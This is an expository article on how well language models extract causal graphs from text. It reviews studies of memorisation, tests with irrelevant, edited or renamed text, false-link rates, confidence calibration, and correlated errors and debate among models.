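GPT-5.5 still returned links for Irma. All of them were in the expert graph (precision 1.00, recall 0.28), but the posts supported none of them. A high score is therefore a bad sign in this experiment, because it suggests that the model drew the links from memory. For Irma, Grok 4.3 had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.25, and Mistral-7B had 0.17 and 0.05. For Harvey, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.13, and Mistral-7B had 0.43 and 0.11. Grok 4.3 declined to produce a graph for Harvey because the evidence was insufficient. The pooled F1 scores for Irma were 0.58 for GPT-5.5, 0.54 for Grok 4.3 and 0.34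 for Mistral-7B. For Harvey they were 0.41 for GPT-5.5 and 0.35 for Mistral-7B.

These percentages describe very small graphs. The Irma reference graph has 8 variables and about 12 links, judging by the distances between graphs that Jeong and colleagues report. GPT-5.5 therefore produced three or four correct links per run when given posts with nothing relevant in them. When given nearly 10,000 relevant posts, it produced five or six correct links and about three incorrect ones. Its precision was higher with the irrelevant posts.

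The links from the irrelevant posts all match the official report, but they aren't evidence from the text because no post in that set reported them. Checking them against the report could therefore wrongly suggest that the extraction had worked, when they add nothing to what the model would have written without any posts. Links from memory aren't reliably true either. In the Harvey run, about half of GPT-5.5's were missing from the reference graph.

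The models may have done well on Irma partly because both storms struck in 2017 and the official reports have been public for years. The training data may include the reports behind the reference graphs. The prompt also helped, because it listed storm variables from which a reader who had never heard of Irma could guess several arrows. The experiment cannot separate knowledge of Irma from knowledge of hurricanes in general, but neither kind of knowledge comes from the posts.

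Jeong and colleagues credit Grok 4.3 with a stricter threshold for evidence. The model applied that threshold to only one of the two storms, so users can't count on it to do so consistently.

As with ReCITE's diagrams, a link can match the reference graph even if the text doesn't support it, so a precision of 0.64 on the relevant posts doesn't mean that the posts supported 64 per cent of the links.

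### Which links a model is likely to supply

Models are most likely to get a causal link right when it appears often in their training text. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, using OLMo-7b-Instruct and BLOOM-7b1, two small models whose training texts anyone can search. They counted statements of the form "A causes B" in each model's training text and then asked the models about the same pairs. OLMo's training text contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and the reverse, "lung cancer causes smoking", 99 times.

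Accuracy rose with the number of mentions. The models also became less confident in a correct link as reversed statements became more common relative to correct ones. Feng and colleagues measured confidence as the share of "yes" answers to a repeated question. The correlations are high, at 0.80 between OLMo's F1 and frequency in one task, but they use averages over groups of questions, which hide much of the variation.

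Common links might also be easier for reasons other than repetition, so Feng and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 invented causal relations between made-up words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted each relation into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy again rose with repetition. When they kept 1,000 correct mentions of each relation and added reversed or negated versions, confidence in the correct relation fell. Because the researchers set the frequencies themselves, this is much stronger evidence that repetition matters.

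Links from memory are likely to mislead when specialists dispute a popular causal story. People write more often about some stories than others, so accounts of a drought destroying a civilisation can outnumber a specialist's rebuttal by thousands to one in the training text. A model asked to read the rebuttal has already been trained on the popular version, and may report the drought link even though the rebuttal rejects it.

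### The causal parrots argument

A broader objection is that models only repeat causal statements. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with altitude and temperature. A person can learn that higher places are colder by taking measurements on mountains and working out which variable drives the other, or by reading it on Wikipedia. A language model learns it by reading, so it will also pick up false statements from other pages.

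The argument starts from the earlier point that observations alone generally can't settle what causes what. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per person, presumably because wealth increases both. A toy version of Zečević and colleagues' example uses three fair coin flips. A country eats a lot of chocolate if the first and second coins land heads, and wins many prizes if the first and third do. The first coin stands for wealth. Then

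P(many prizes) = 1/4

P(many prizes | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many prizes | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4

The "do" means that somebody makes the country eat chocolate, which has no effect on prizes. A table of countries shows only the first two numbers, and they look just as they would if chocolate helped. But anyone who has read that wealth explains both the chocolate and the prizes can give the third number. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole, because text can contain the causal assumptions that ordinary data lack. They conjecture that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it is only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it best reduced its training error.

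They acknowledge that proving the conjecture is nearly infeasible, since it would require tracing the relevant facts through the training data. It also seems too strong for reading tasks. In their own tests, GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of made-up causes such as "Quab" and "Blaong". It can't have memorised what a Quab causes unless the questions were in its training data, which the researchers suspected but couldn't confirm. The conjecture is much more plausible for elicitation, where the model has no document or measurements and little to work from except what others wrote.

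The usual reply is that recalled knowledge can still be useful, just as most people know that mountain tops are cold without having measured the temperature there. Feng and colleagues point to work that combines models' causal knowledge, even if it is memorised, with statistical methods. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) combines a model's judgments with a graph learned from data. The combination raised F1 by 0.118 over the better of the two alone on a network about diarrhoea, but lowered it by 0.039 on one about construction. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) takes the stricter view that models may assist with causal discovery but shouldn't decide which links to accept.

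The reply is persuasive where researchers have data they can use to correct a bad guess, but in archaeology there may be none. A historian can still use a recalled link to decide what to look for, but shouldn't count it as another source, because it summarizes unknown sources.

### Testing with irrelevant text

Anyone can repeat the hurricane control without data or an expert graph. The tester keeps the prompt and the list of variables, replaces the documents with others of similar length on an unrelated subject, and runs the model several times. If the model still returns links between rainfall and abandoned cities, those links came from memory or from guesses based on the variable names.

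An empty result is less informative, because unrelated text can suppress what a model would otherwise recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that models disregarded their trained answer in over 60 per cent of cases when an irrelevant passage came first. A lawnmower manual is also obviously the wrong document. A model is probably more likely to supply causes from memory when given a report on the right civilisation that never mentions why its cities emptied, so a harder test would use the real document with its causal passages removed.

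Whether relying on memory is a fault depends on the task. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) told models that fatty food causes heart attacks and then asked whether excessive rain leads to flooding. GPT-5 was nearly perfect on questions like this, where the right response is to ignore the irrelevant premise and answer from memory. In an extraction task, the same behaviour would produce a link that the text doesn't support.

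The test also can't show where a particular link in the real run came from. A model may be able to supply "storm surge → flooding" from memory and still have found it in a post. Only checking the quoted passage can confirm that the post contains it.

### Testing with edited text

A second test changes the document so that it contradicts the model's memory. For example, a tester could rewrite a passage that claims drought emptied the cities so that it denies this or reverses cause and effect, then run the extraction again. If the model still returns the original link, it has probably relied on memory.

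*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4o. In one invented story, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier, which improves her thinking. A model asked whether the stressful job leads to happiness should answer "yes" based on the story, whatever it has learned about stress. The researchers also built narratives from real sentences in CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from the web. They asked the model which links were atypical, such as a path from streambank erosion to higher prices, and then compared its accuracy on those links and on ordinary ones.

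| Narratives | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Whole graph extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sentences, no conflict with memory | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Real sentences, conflict with memory | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |
| Model-written sentences, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Model-written sentences, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |

Asking the model about one pair at a time produced poor results when the text contradicted its memory, and step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. Accuracy was much higher when the model wrote out the whole graph and the researchers read the answer from it. In their invented stories, this gain disappeared when they gave the model both the graph and the story and asked again. These results are encouraging for systems that extract graphs, but they are also a good reason not to check a graph by asking a model afterwards whether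 A causes B. However, the narratives were short and stated their causal links explicitly.

In the later study of causal questions, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder found that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 did little better than guessing when a premise contradicted what they had learned. But those questions were harder than extraction because the models had to combine the false premise with true background knowledge. In one question, the premise was that excessive rain expands deserts, and the model had to decide whether rain therefore promotes cactus growth. Even a careful person might hesitate to answer that.

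Jeripity Venkata got very different results with plain factual questions. He showed models a single sentence naming the wrong director, author or genre for a work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. When the models had first committed to their own answers, these rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent. In that second condition, the models were less likely to follow the sentence if the fact was well known. The odds fell by 31 to 40 per cent with each roughly 2.7-fold increase in Wikipedia page views. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding about repetition, which came from much older models.

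The wording of the task also mattered. Models told to use only the document stayed close to 100 per cent, while models told to use their own knowledge fell to between 6 and 71 per cent. None of these facts were causal, and copying a name is easier than following an argument. But when extracting causal links, it probably also helps to ask only for links from the document and to avoid asking for the model's opinion before it reads.

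Edits can distort the test. Jeripity Venkata compares two older studies that seemed to contradict each other. In one, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47 per cent of the time. In the other, researchers used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models followed them about 96 per cent of the time. If an editor changes one sentence about drought but leaves ten pages that presuppose the original claim, a model that returns the original link may be reading those pages correctly.

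A denial also tests whether the model can process negation, which some programs can't, as Hagen and colleagues showed in their work on counterclaims. Denying an unfamiliar link in the same words can help separate trouble with negation from reliance on memory. If the model handles "the canal tax did not reduce the wool trade" but not "drought did not empty the cities", memory is the more likely explanation.

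Passing this test shows that a model will follow a text that openly contradicts its memory. Most documents either agree with the model's memory or don't mention the link, and the test covers neither case.

### Testing with renamed or invented variables

A third test replaces familiar terms with made-up words. If a text claims that less "brask" reduces the "zorbal", a model can extract the link only by reading. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, used this method to test 11 models on turning causal sentences into diagrams. OpenAI's o1 scored 100 per cent. GPT-4o found all the links but struggled with some signs when quantities were decreasing. Even models from early 2025 could therefore extract clearly stated links without help from memory.

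A user can check whether links come from the model's memory by replacing each variable in the document with a placeholder. If links disappear even though the text still states them, the model was relying on the names. Yu and Zhou (2026) did this with causal reasoning questions in *Caliper*, changing "smoking" to X1 and "cancer" to X2 while keeping the causal structure and the probabilities. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8 to 54.2 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Nine larger models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, lost 6.7 points on average. In the small models, accuracy fell by 21.3 points for stories about vaccines and 12.1 for stories about smoking, but hardly at all when the original questions already used made-up words.

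Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning without familiar names. That may be too harsh, because the larger models had to answer without working through the questions first. Placeholders may also make questions harder to follow. Yu and Zhou reject this explanation because accuracy didn't fall on questions about plain observations, but it was already 50.8 per cent on those questions and could hardly have fallen further. The larger models lost 29.6 and 18.0 points on two other benchmarks, but those tests replaced every noun with a placeholder, which removes information that anyone would need to answer.

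Results are just as mixed in causal discovery, where models propose graphs from variable names or descriptions. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) replaced the variable names with names of animals, colours or atoms. One method's F1 on Asia, a small medical network, fell from 0.94 to 0.62, while another's stayed at 0.67. Such a drop could occur because the model had memorised the original graph or just because the new names were not meaningful. Memorisation is plausible because models can rebuild some benchmark graphs without any context, as *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) found. *DMCD* (2026) tried to separate these explanations by using neutral names and rewording the descriptions without changing their meaning. It found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its results.

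Rewording of this kind makes the benchmark harder to identify but may still leave clues to the answer. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, disguised names made many networks harder to recognise, but they hardly changed Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of how much the prompts revealed about cause and effect. With the standard prompt, the rating for the Asia network fell from 7 out of 10 to 6.

A drop in performance after renaming can also occur without memorisation. *ALIAS* (2026) tested models that write formal specifications for software. Renaming reduced the number of correct answers from Opus 4.8 by about a third, but the loss was concentrated in tasks where the grader required names that the instructions never mentioned, which no model could have guessed once they were random. A fair test should therefore also measure the drop from renaming variables in a text the model can't have seen before,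 and attribute only the extra drop on familiar material to memory.

Renaming also prevents a model from using background knowledge that a good reader would use. With placeholders, the earlier monsoon sentence becomes "As X1 weakened, less X2 came down the X3", which could describe a coincidence, so a model that drops this link may be reading more cautiously rather than badly. In long documents, renaming may also fail to hide the subject, since a model could still recognize the Indus in a passage about brick cities emptying along a river named X3.

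## False links, confidence scores and agreement between models

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, gave models the names and short descriptions of variables but no text, which is the reverse of replacing the names in a text with placeholders. This tests elicitation, so their error rates don't measure how well the same models would read a document. The rates are relevant to systems like DEMOCRITUS and to any extraction system that falls back on memory.

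The 12 models are open-weight (anyone can download them) and have 4 to 72 billion parameters. For every ordered pair of variables in a graph, Kumar and colleagues asked each model whether A causes B. The model had to answer yes or no and give a confidence from 0 to 100. They asked each question in five ways: with names only, with definitions, with definitions and a request to reason step by step, with definitions and five worked examples, and with all of these together. Six reference graphs contained 41,354 ordered pairs in total, so with 12 models and five prompts there were about 2.5 million questions. Much stronger models exist and would probably make fewer of the errors below.

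### Too many links

The six graphs come from a collection of 35 that Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *CausalGraphBench*, assembled from repositories and published papers. They range from a textbook example about lung disease (AsiaM) to a system for interpreting electrical signals from muscles (Munin1). The results for the five larger models, averaged over prompts, were:

| Graph | Variables | Links | Share of ordered pairs that are linked | Precision | Recall |
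|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM | 7 | 8 | 19.0% | 0.608 | 0.830 |
| River Status | 15 | 25 | 11.9% | 0.216 | 0.597 |
| COVID | 20 | 26 | 6.8% | 0.412 | 0.545 |
| Coal Gasifier | 39 | 39 | 2.6% | 0.069 | 0.505 |
| Hepar2 | 70 | 123 | 2.5% | 0.086 | 0.593 |
| Munin1 | 186 | 273 | 0.8% | 0.018 | 0.480 |

Across the 12 models, recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. In those 68, the model reported more links than the experts drew.

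Hepar2, a graph for diagnosing liver disease, shows why this is so costly. Its 70 variables make 70 × 69 = 4,830 ordered pairs, of which 123 are links and 4,707 are not. At the reported precision and recall,

true links found = 0.593 × 123 ≈ 73

links reported = 73 / 0.086 ≈ 850

false links = 850 − 73 ≈ 775

The models missed 50 links and added about 775 false ones. The real average is nearer 870, judging by the number of corrections that Kumar and colleagues say the graphs needed. The lower figure comes from averaging precision over many runs, which hides the worst ones. An average of 775 errors on 4,707 absent links is an error rate of 16 per cent, so a model can be right about five out of six absent links and still produce a graph in which eleven out of twelve links are false.

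In a small graph, the same error rates would produce a much smaller share of false links. AsiaM has 34 absent links, so a model that wrongly accepted 16 per cent of them and found 59 per cent of the true ones would return about five false links and five true ones. On Hepar2, a model with the same recall would have to accept no more than 1.6 per cent of the absent links for half the links it returned to be right.

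The models did better than chance on Hepar2, where random answers would have a precision of 2.5 per cent and theirs was more than three times that. The number of variables isn't the only thing that affects scores, since the larger models scored higher on COVID than on River Status, which has fewer variables. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models do better when a graph is about widely known concepts. This is a concern for anyone eliciting a graph on a specialised subject, where there are many variables, few direct links and little popular writing.

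### Indirect and reversed links

Kumar and colleagues sorted the absent links by how the two variables are related in the reference graph. In the earlier rainfall example, rainfall → trade would be an indirect link and discharge → rainfall would be a reversed one.

| Type of absent link | Questions | Wrongly answered "yes" | Wrongly answered "yes" with confidence of at least 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
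| Indirect | 161,520 | 40.0% | 32.3% |
| Reversed | 29,559 | 36.0% | 30.4% |
| Other | 2,256,303 | 28.2% | 22.1% |

The models were more likely to be wrong when the variables were causally related in some way. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models recognise that variables are related but do not reliably identify whether the link is direct or which way it runs. Even so, 89 per cent of the false links came from "other" pairs, because these are so numerous. Indirect pairs produced 9 per cent and reversed pairs 1.5 per cent. The "other" group also includes pairs with a shared cause, such as discharge and the harvest, but Kumar and colleagues did not count these separately.

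These percentages mostly reflect one graph, Munin1, which supplied 83 per cent of the questions. But the difference between indirect and other pairs appeared in all six graphs, and the difference between reversed and other pairs appeared in five.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the 40 per cent. The paper describes the task as deciding whether A *directly* causes B, but all five prompts begin with the question of whether A causes B. Three mention directness only in the request for a confidence score, and the two for step-by-step reasoning don't tell the model to consider it. In the rainfall example, the correct answer to "Does rainfall cause trade?" is yes, but the scoring would count that answer as an error.

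Kumar and colleagues also tested a clearer question on four models and four graphs, with three possible answers: A directly causes B, B directly causes A, or neither. The models still drew too many links, so ambiguous wording is not the whole explanation. On the Munin1 graph, Phi-4 linked 13 per cent of the pairs that should have had no link, and Llama 3.3 70B linked 91 per cent.

Worked examples can also encourage false links. The models gave a confident false "yes" to 13.6 per cent of indirect pairs when given only names, and to 55.2 per cent when the prompt combined examples with step-by-step reasoning. Three of the five examples had the answer "yes", while in Hepar2 "yes" is correct for one pair in 39. The models may have copied the proportion of "yes" answers in the examples as well as the format.

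#### Why reversals are common here and rare in reading

For pairs that the reference graph links, the models accepted the correct direction about 51 per cent of the time, judging by their recall, and the reverse direction 36 per cent of the time. About two in five of the arrows they reported between these pairs were therefore reversed. In ReCITE, where models read papers, between 2 and 5 per cent were reversed.

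One reason is that a text usually makes the direction of cause and effect clear. An author who argues that the river carried trade is unlikely to mean that trade created the river. Another reason is that Kumar and colleagues asked about each direction separately, so a model could answer "yes" to both, whereas a model that lists the links in a paper normally writes each one once.

*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* suggests that the form of the question accounts for much of the difference. Its three commercial models also worked from names and descriptions, but they had to propose a whole graph at once. They had no text to settle the direction of a link, yet when their pooled answers included a true link, the direction was right 96 per cent of the time. Only 7 per cent of the false links were reversals, while 31 per cent were indirect effects and 30 per cent joined variables with a common cause.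 However, the models were different from Kumar's, and pooling 18 answers per graph probably removed some errors.

Babakov and colleagues tested GPT-4o both ways on graphs of up to ten variables. It produced 1.49 false links for every true link in the reference graph when asked about one pair at a time, and 0.26 when asked to list all the links in a single answer. However, it missed 39 per cent of the true links when listing them all at once, compared with 18 per cent when asked about pairs. Babakov and colleagues think that asking about two variables makes a model exaggerate the connection between them. A simpler possibility is that a model writing out a whole graph has learned roughly how many arrows such diagrams usually contain.

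Asking for the whole graph is therefore better, but it isn't enough. Babakov and colleagues count the corrections needed to turn the model's graph into the reference graph and divide by the number of true links. Across all 35 graphs, GPT-4o's single answer scored 1.0. An empty graph would also score exactly 1, because every true link would need to be added and none would need to be removed.

### Graphs the models may have seen before

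Published graphs are convenient tests, but a model may have memorised them during training. To check for this, Babakov and colleagues give a model only the source of a graph, such as a website or paper, and ask it to list the variables. If the number of variables listed is within 15 per cent of the correct number, and the list covers more than 85 per cent of the graph's variables, they also ask for the links.

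GPT-4o passed the first stage for three graphs and Llama 3.3 for two. Both then reproduced a four-link graph about lung cancer perfectly. GPT-4o listed the variables of a larger graph about patient monitoring but got many of its links wrong. In the main test, GPT-4o's answers needed 0.06 corrections per true link on small graphs it seemed to know, compared with 0.8 on other small graphs. Some of that gap may be because famous textbook examples are also easy.

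Kumar and colleagues ran the same audit on all 72 combinations of model and graph. The audit flagged five, all involving AsiaM, the graph with by far the best scores in the table above. Llama 3.3 70B rebuilt AsiaM almost completely, with an F1 of 0.941. The AsiaM scores are therefore poor evidence of how a model would perform on a new subject.

A clean audit is weaker evidence, especially for a large graph. No model could list more than 17 of Munin1's 186 variables, but a model might have learned many of the links from a paper without being able to list the variables. In this study, familiarity with the graph could only have improved the scores, so it can't explain the hundreds of false links.

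### Four ways to measure confidence

A user can tolerate many false links if the system indicates which ones to doubt. Kumar and colleagues compared four sources of confidence. The simplest is the number that the model states:

stated confidence = number from 0 to 100 / 100

Another method uses logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next word. If z(yes) and z(no) are the scores for the two answers, then

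p(yes) = exp(z(yes)) / [exp(z(yes)) + exp(z(no))]

logit-based confidence = the larger of p(yes) and 1 − p(yes)

The remaining two use agreement. One takes a single model's answers to the five prompts, and the other takes the answers of several models to the same prompt:

agreement across prompts = prompts that give the majority answer / 5

agreement across models = models that give the majority answer / number of models

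If four of five models output "yes" when asked whether drought reduced trade, the combined answer is "yes" with a confidence of 0.8. With five models, the score can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Kumar and colleagues calculated agreement separately for the seven small models and the five large ones.

To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bands of confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers:

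calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × (average confidence − share correct)²

A perfect error is zero. Because the formula squares the gaps, an error of 0.20 corresponds to a typical gap of about 45 percentage points. They also calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A measure that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

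| Source of confidence | Calibration error, small models | Calibration error, large models | AUROC, small models | AUROC, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.229 | 0.205 | 0.358 | 0.448 |
| Logit-based | 0.226 | 0.217 | 0.611 | 0.582 |
| Agreement across prompts | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.661 | 0.772 |
| Agreement across models | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.692 | 0.704 |

Stated confidence predicts whether an answer is correct worse than chance does (AUROC below 0.5), partly because of how it is scored. Three prompts ask for the model's confidence "that A directly causes B", so a model that is sure there is no link could reasonably answer "no, 5%". Kumar and colleagues treat the number as confidence in the answer, so if there is indeed no link, they would score this as a correct answer given with almost no confidence.

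The worked examples clear up that ambiguity by showing answers such as "No, 90%". With them, the calibration error of Qwen3 32B on Hepar2 fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but its AUROC remained very low, at 0.16. The examples may have caused a new problem, because they pair "yes" with confidences of 93 to 98 per cent and "no" with 88 or 90. A model that copies this pattern will give its highest confidences to "yes" answers, which are usually wrong on these graphs.

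The ambiguity doesn't affect false links, since a "yes" means the same thing under either reading. Among the false links, 84.6 per cent of the reversed ones, 80.8 per cent of the indirect ones and 78.4 per cent of the others had a stated confidence of at least 80. Discarding every link below 80 would therefore leave about four-fifths of the false links in the graph.

Logit-based confidence was often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong, but some of this looks like a measurement fault. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned step by step about Hepar2, its logit-based calibration error was 0.95. That implies an almost certain "yes" for nearly every pair, although most of the model's written answers were "no". The scores may have been taken before the model reasoned.

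Agreement between models did better than stated confidence in all six graphs on every measure, but Kumar and colleagues report that none of the differences was statistically significant. Their test uses one score per graph, so even if one method wins on all six, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁶, or about 0.031. Correcting for six comparisons raises it to 0.1875. Six graphs are therefore too few for any result to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, and the lack of significance is no reason to think the advantage is absent.

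Part of the advantage may come from averaging out noise. Kumar and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the answers fairly random, and the majority of five such answers varies less than a single answer.

Good calibration is also little evidence that a method finds links. A program that always answered "no" with 93 per cent confidence would find no links, yet it would be right 93 per cent of the time on average over the six graphs, compared with 82 per cent for the best method in the study. Its calibration error would be about 0.004, lower than any in the table.

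A more practical test is to keep only the links on which a model's answers agree. For the large models, requiring the answers to at least four of the five prompts to agree removed 45 per cent of the links and raised average precision from 0.25 to 0.33. Two-thirds of the remaining links were still wrong, and F1 hardly changed because the filter also removed true links.

### The chance that five models share an error

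Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, though people often treat the two alike. Independent witnesses are unlikely to invent the same story, but language models learn from much of the same public text and may repeat its mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

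P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose each model accepts 20 per cent of absent links, roughly the rate for the larger models on Hepar2. If their errors are independent, both models will accept the same 4 per cent of absent links. With a correlation of 0.39, this rises to 10.2 per cent.

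For five models, a correlation between pairs isn't enough to fix the answer, and some further assumption is necessary. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock predictions by language models, uses a standard one. Each question has its own underlying chance of a given answer, drawn from a beta distribution, and the models answer independently once that chance is set. For absent links, this means that some are so plausible that almost every model accepts them, while others fool almost none. The chance that all five accept an absent link is then

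P(all five) = product, for i = 0 to 4, of [p(1 − ρ) + iρ] / [1 − ρ + iρ]

If five models each accept a false link 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that all five accept it is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the first model still accepts the link 20 per cent of the time, but each later model is more likely to accept it when all the earlier ones have. The probability is then 51 per cent for the second model, 65 for the third, 73 for the fourth and 78 for the fifth. Multiplying all five probabilities gives 3.7 per cent, more than a hundred times the figure for independent errors.

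The effect on a graph depends on how many absent links there are. The next table applies the formula to Hepar2, assuming that each model accepts 60 per cent of the 123 true links and 20 per cent of the 4,707 absent ones:

| Correlation | Chance that all five accept an absent link | True links all five accept | False links all five accept | Share of unanimous links that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
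| 0 | 0.03% | 10 | 2 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 26 | 77 | 25% |
| 0.39 | 3.7% | 35 | 176 | 17% |
| 0.52 | 6.4% | 44 | 299 | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 74 | 941 | 7% |

A single model's links would be right 7 per cent of the time. Unanimous agreement between models would raise this to 86 per cent if their errors were independent, but to only 17 per cent if the errors had a correlation of 0.39. Agreement is then still some evidence for a link, but far weaker evidence than the same number of independent models would provide.

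The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation between these models on these graphs and the formula assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated. The formula may also be too optimistic. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that, on open-ended mathematics and coding tasks, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs implied.

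### Measured correlations

The value of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to checking whether a passage supports a causal link. Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

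effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, so adding more models of the same kind would help very little. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent. The panel as a whole scored 72.0 per cent, and the best single model scored 71.8 per cent.

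Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the majority among annotators can be narrow. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall. The models also shared a bias. In about half the cases where all nine were wrong, they reported a contradiction that the annotators didn't.

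Correlations differ on other tasks, and many are higher. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that sorted software packages had a correlation of about 0.52, making them equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations. The three models in *Unanimously Bullish* had a correlation of 0.96, so consulting all three was hardly better than consulting one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting and stock picking resemble elicitation in that the model has no passage that settles the answer.

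Models often fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answers. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

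Choosing models from different companies does little to reduce the false claims that both accept. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families, using classifiers that read each model's internal state to predict whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. In the formula for two models, lower correlation shrinks only the second term, so the gain can be cancelled if the more independent model makes more mistakes.

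Models from different companies don't always make independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors, so as models improve, agreement between them may become less useful for finding the mistakes that remain.

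Asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker check, because every answer comes from the same training. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples for each case. In one set of results on the science questions, self-consistency reached 0.8 in 77 per cent of cases, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. Babakov and colleagues had one model play three experts who voted on each link. With GPT-4o, this did no better than a single answer, but the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B made about half as many errors.

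Combining models can still help. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, using three models instead of the best one raised F1 from 0.714 to 0.760, though that system also learned from data, which could correct errors the models shared. In reading tasks, checking whether models agree should be a good way to catch slips that differ from model to model, such as a skipped paragraph or a garbled variable name. Repeating the extraction on the same paper, as in some work on economics papers, can also catch such slips.

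Two models can make the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues found that, on three reading tasks, between 8 and 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, compared with less than 3 per cent for simple factual statements. Some of these errors can be detected because both models also accept the opposite claim, but the rest look the same as correct agreement.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence for a causal link when their answers come from separate sources. If five models all give the answer that drought emptied the Indus cities, the popular account in their training text is enough to explain the agreement, so the agreement adds little evidence. Disagreement is often more useful, because when models give opposite answers, at least one must be wrong, which makes the link a good candidate for a person to check.

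### Debate between models

Some researchers have models argue rather than vote. Sng, Zhang and Mueller (2024) made an early attempt at this with causal graphs in *A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery*. An algorithm had drawn a graph from data on nine variables related to life expectancy, and they had language models check its 18 links.

Sng and colleagues had a model rate ten statements about each link from 1 to 4. Two were general, such as "changing A causes a change in B", and eight were specific, such as "higher A causes lower B". They counted a hallucination when the general ratings indicated that A was the cause but the specific ratings indicated no cause, or the other way round. Because this definition covers only inconsistency between answers, a model could be consistently wrong without hallucinating in this sense.

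Six models gave inconsistent ratings for 50 per cent of the links on average. The inconsistency rate fell to 12.5 per cent with debates, in which one model argued that A affects B, another argued the reverse, and a third weighed their answers and gave the final rating.

That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two most consistent models to begin with, acted as arbiters. Each had an inconsistency rate of 27.8 per cent on its own, so the fairer comparison is between 27.8 and 12.5. Each debate covered 18 links, so the best result, 5.6 per cent, is one inconsistent link and the worst, 16.7 per cent, is three. The researchers also assigned the debaters' positions by giving each debater text stating which side was true.

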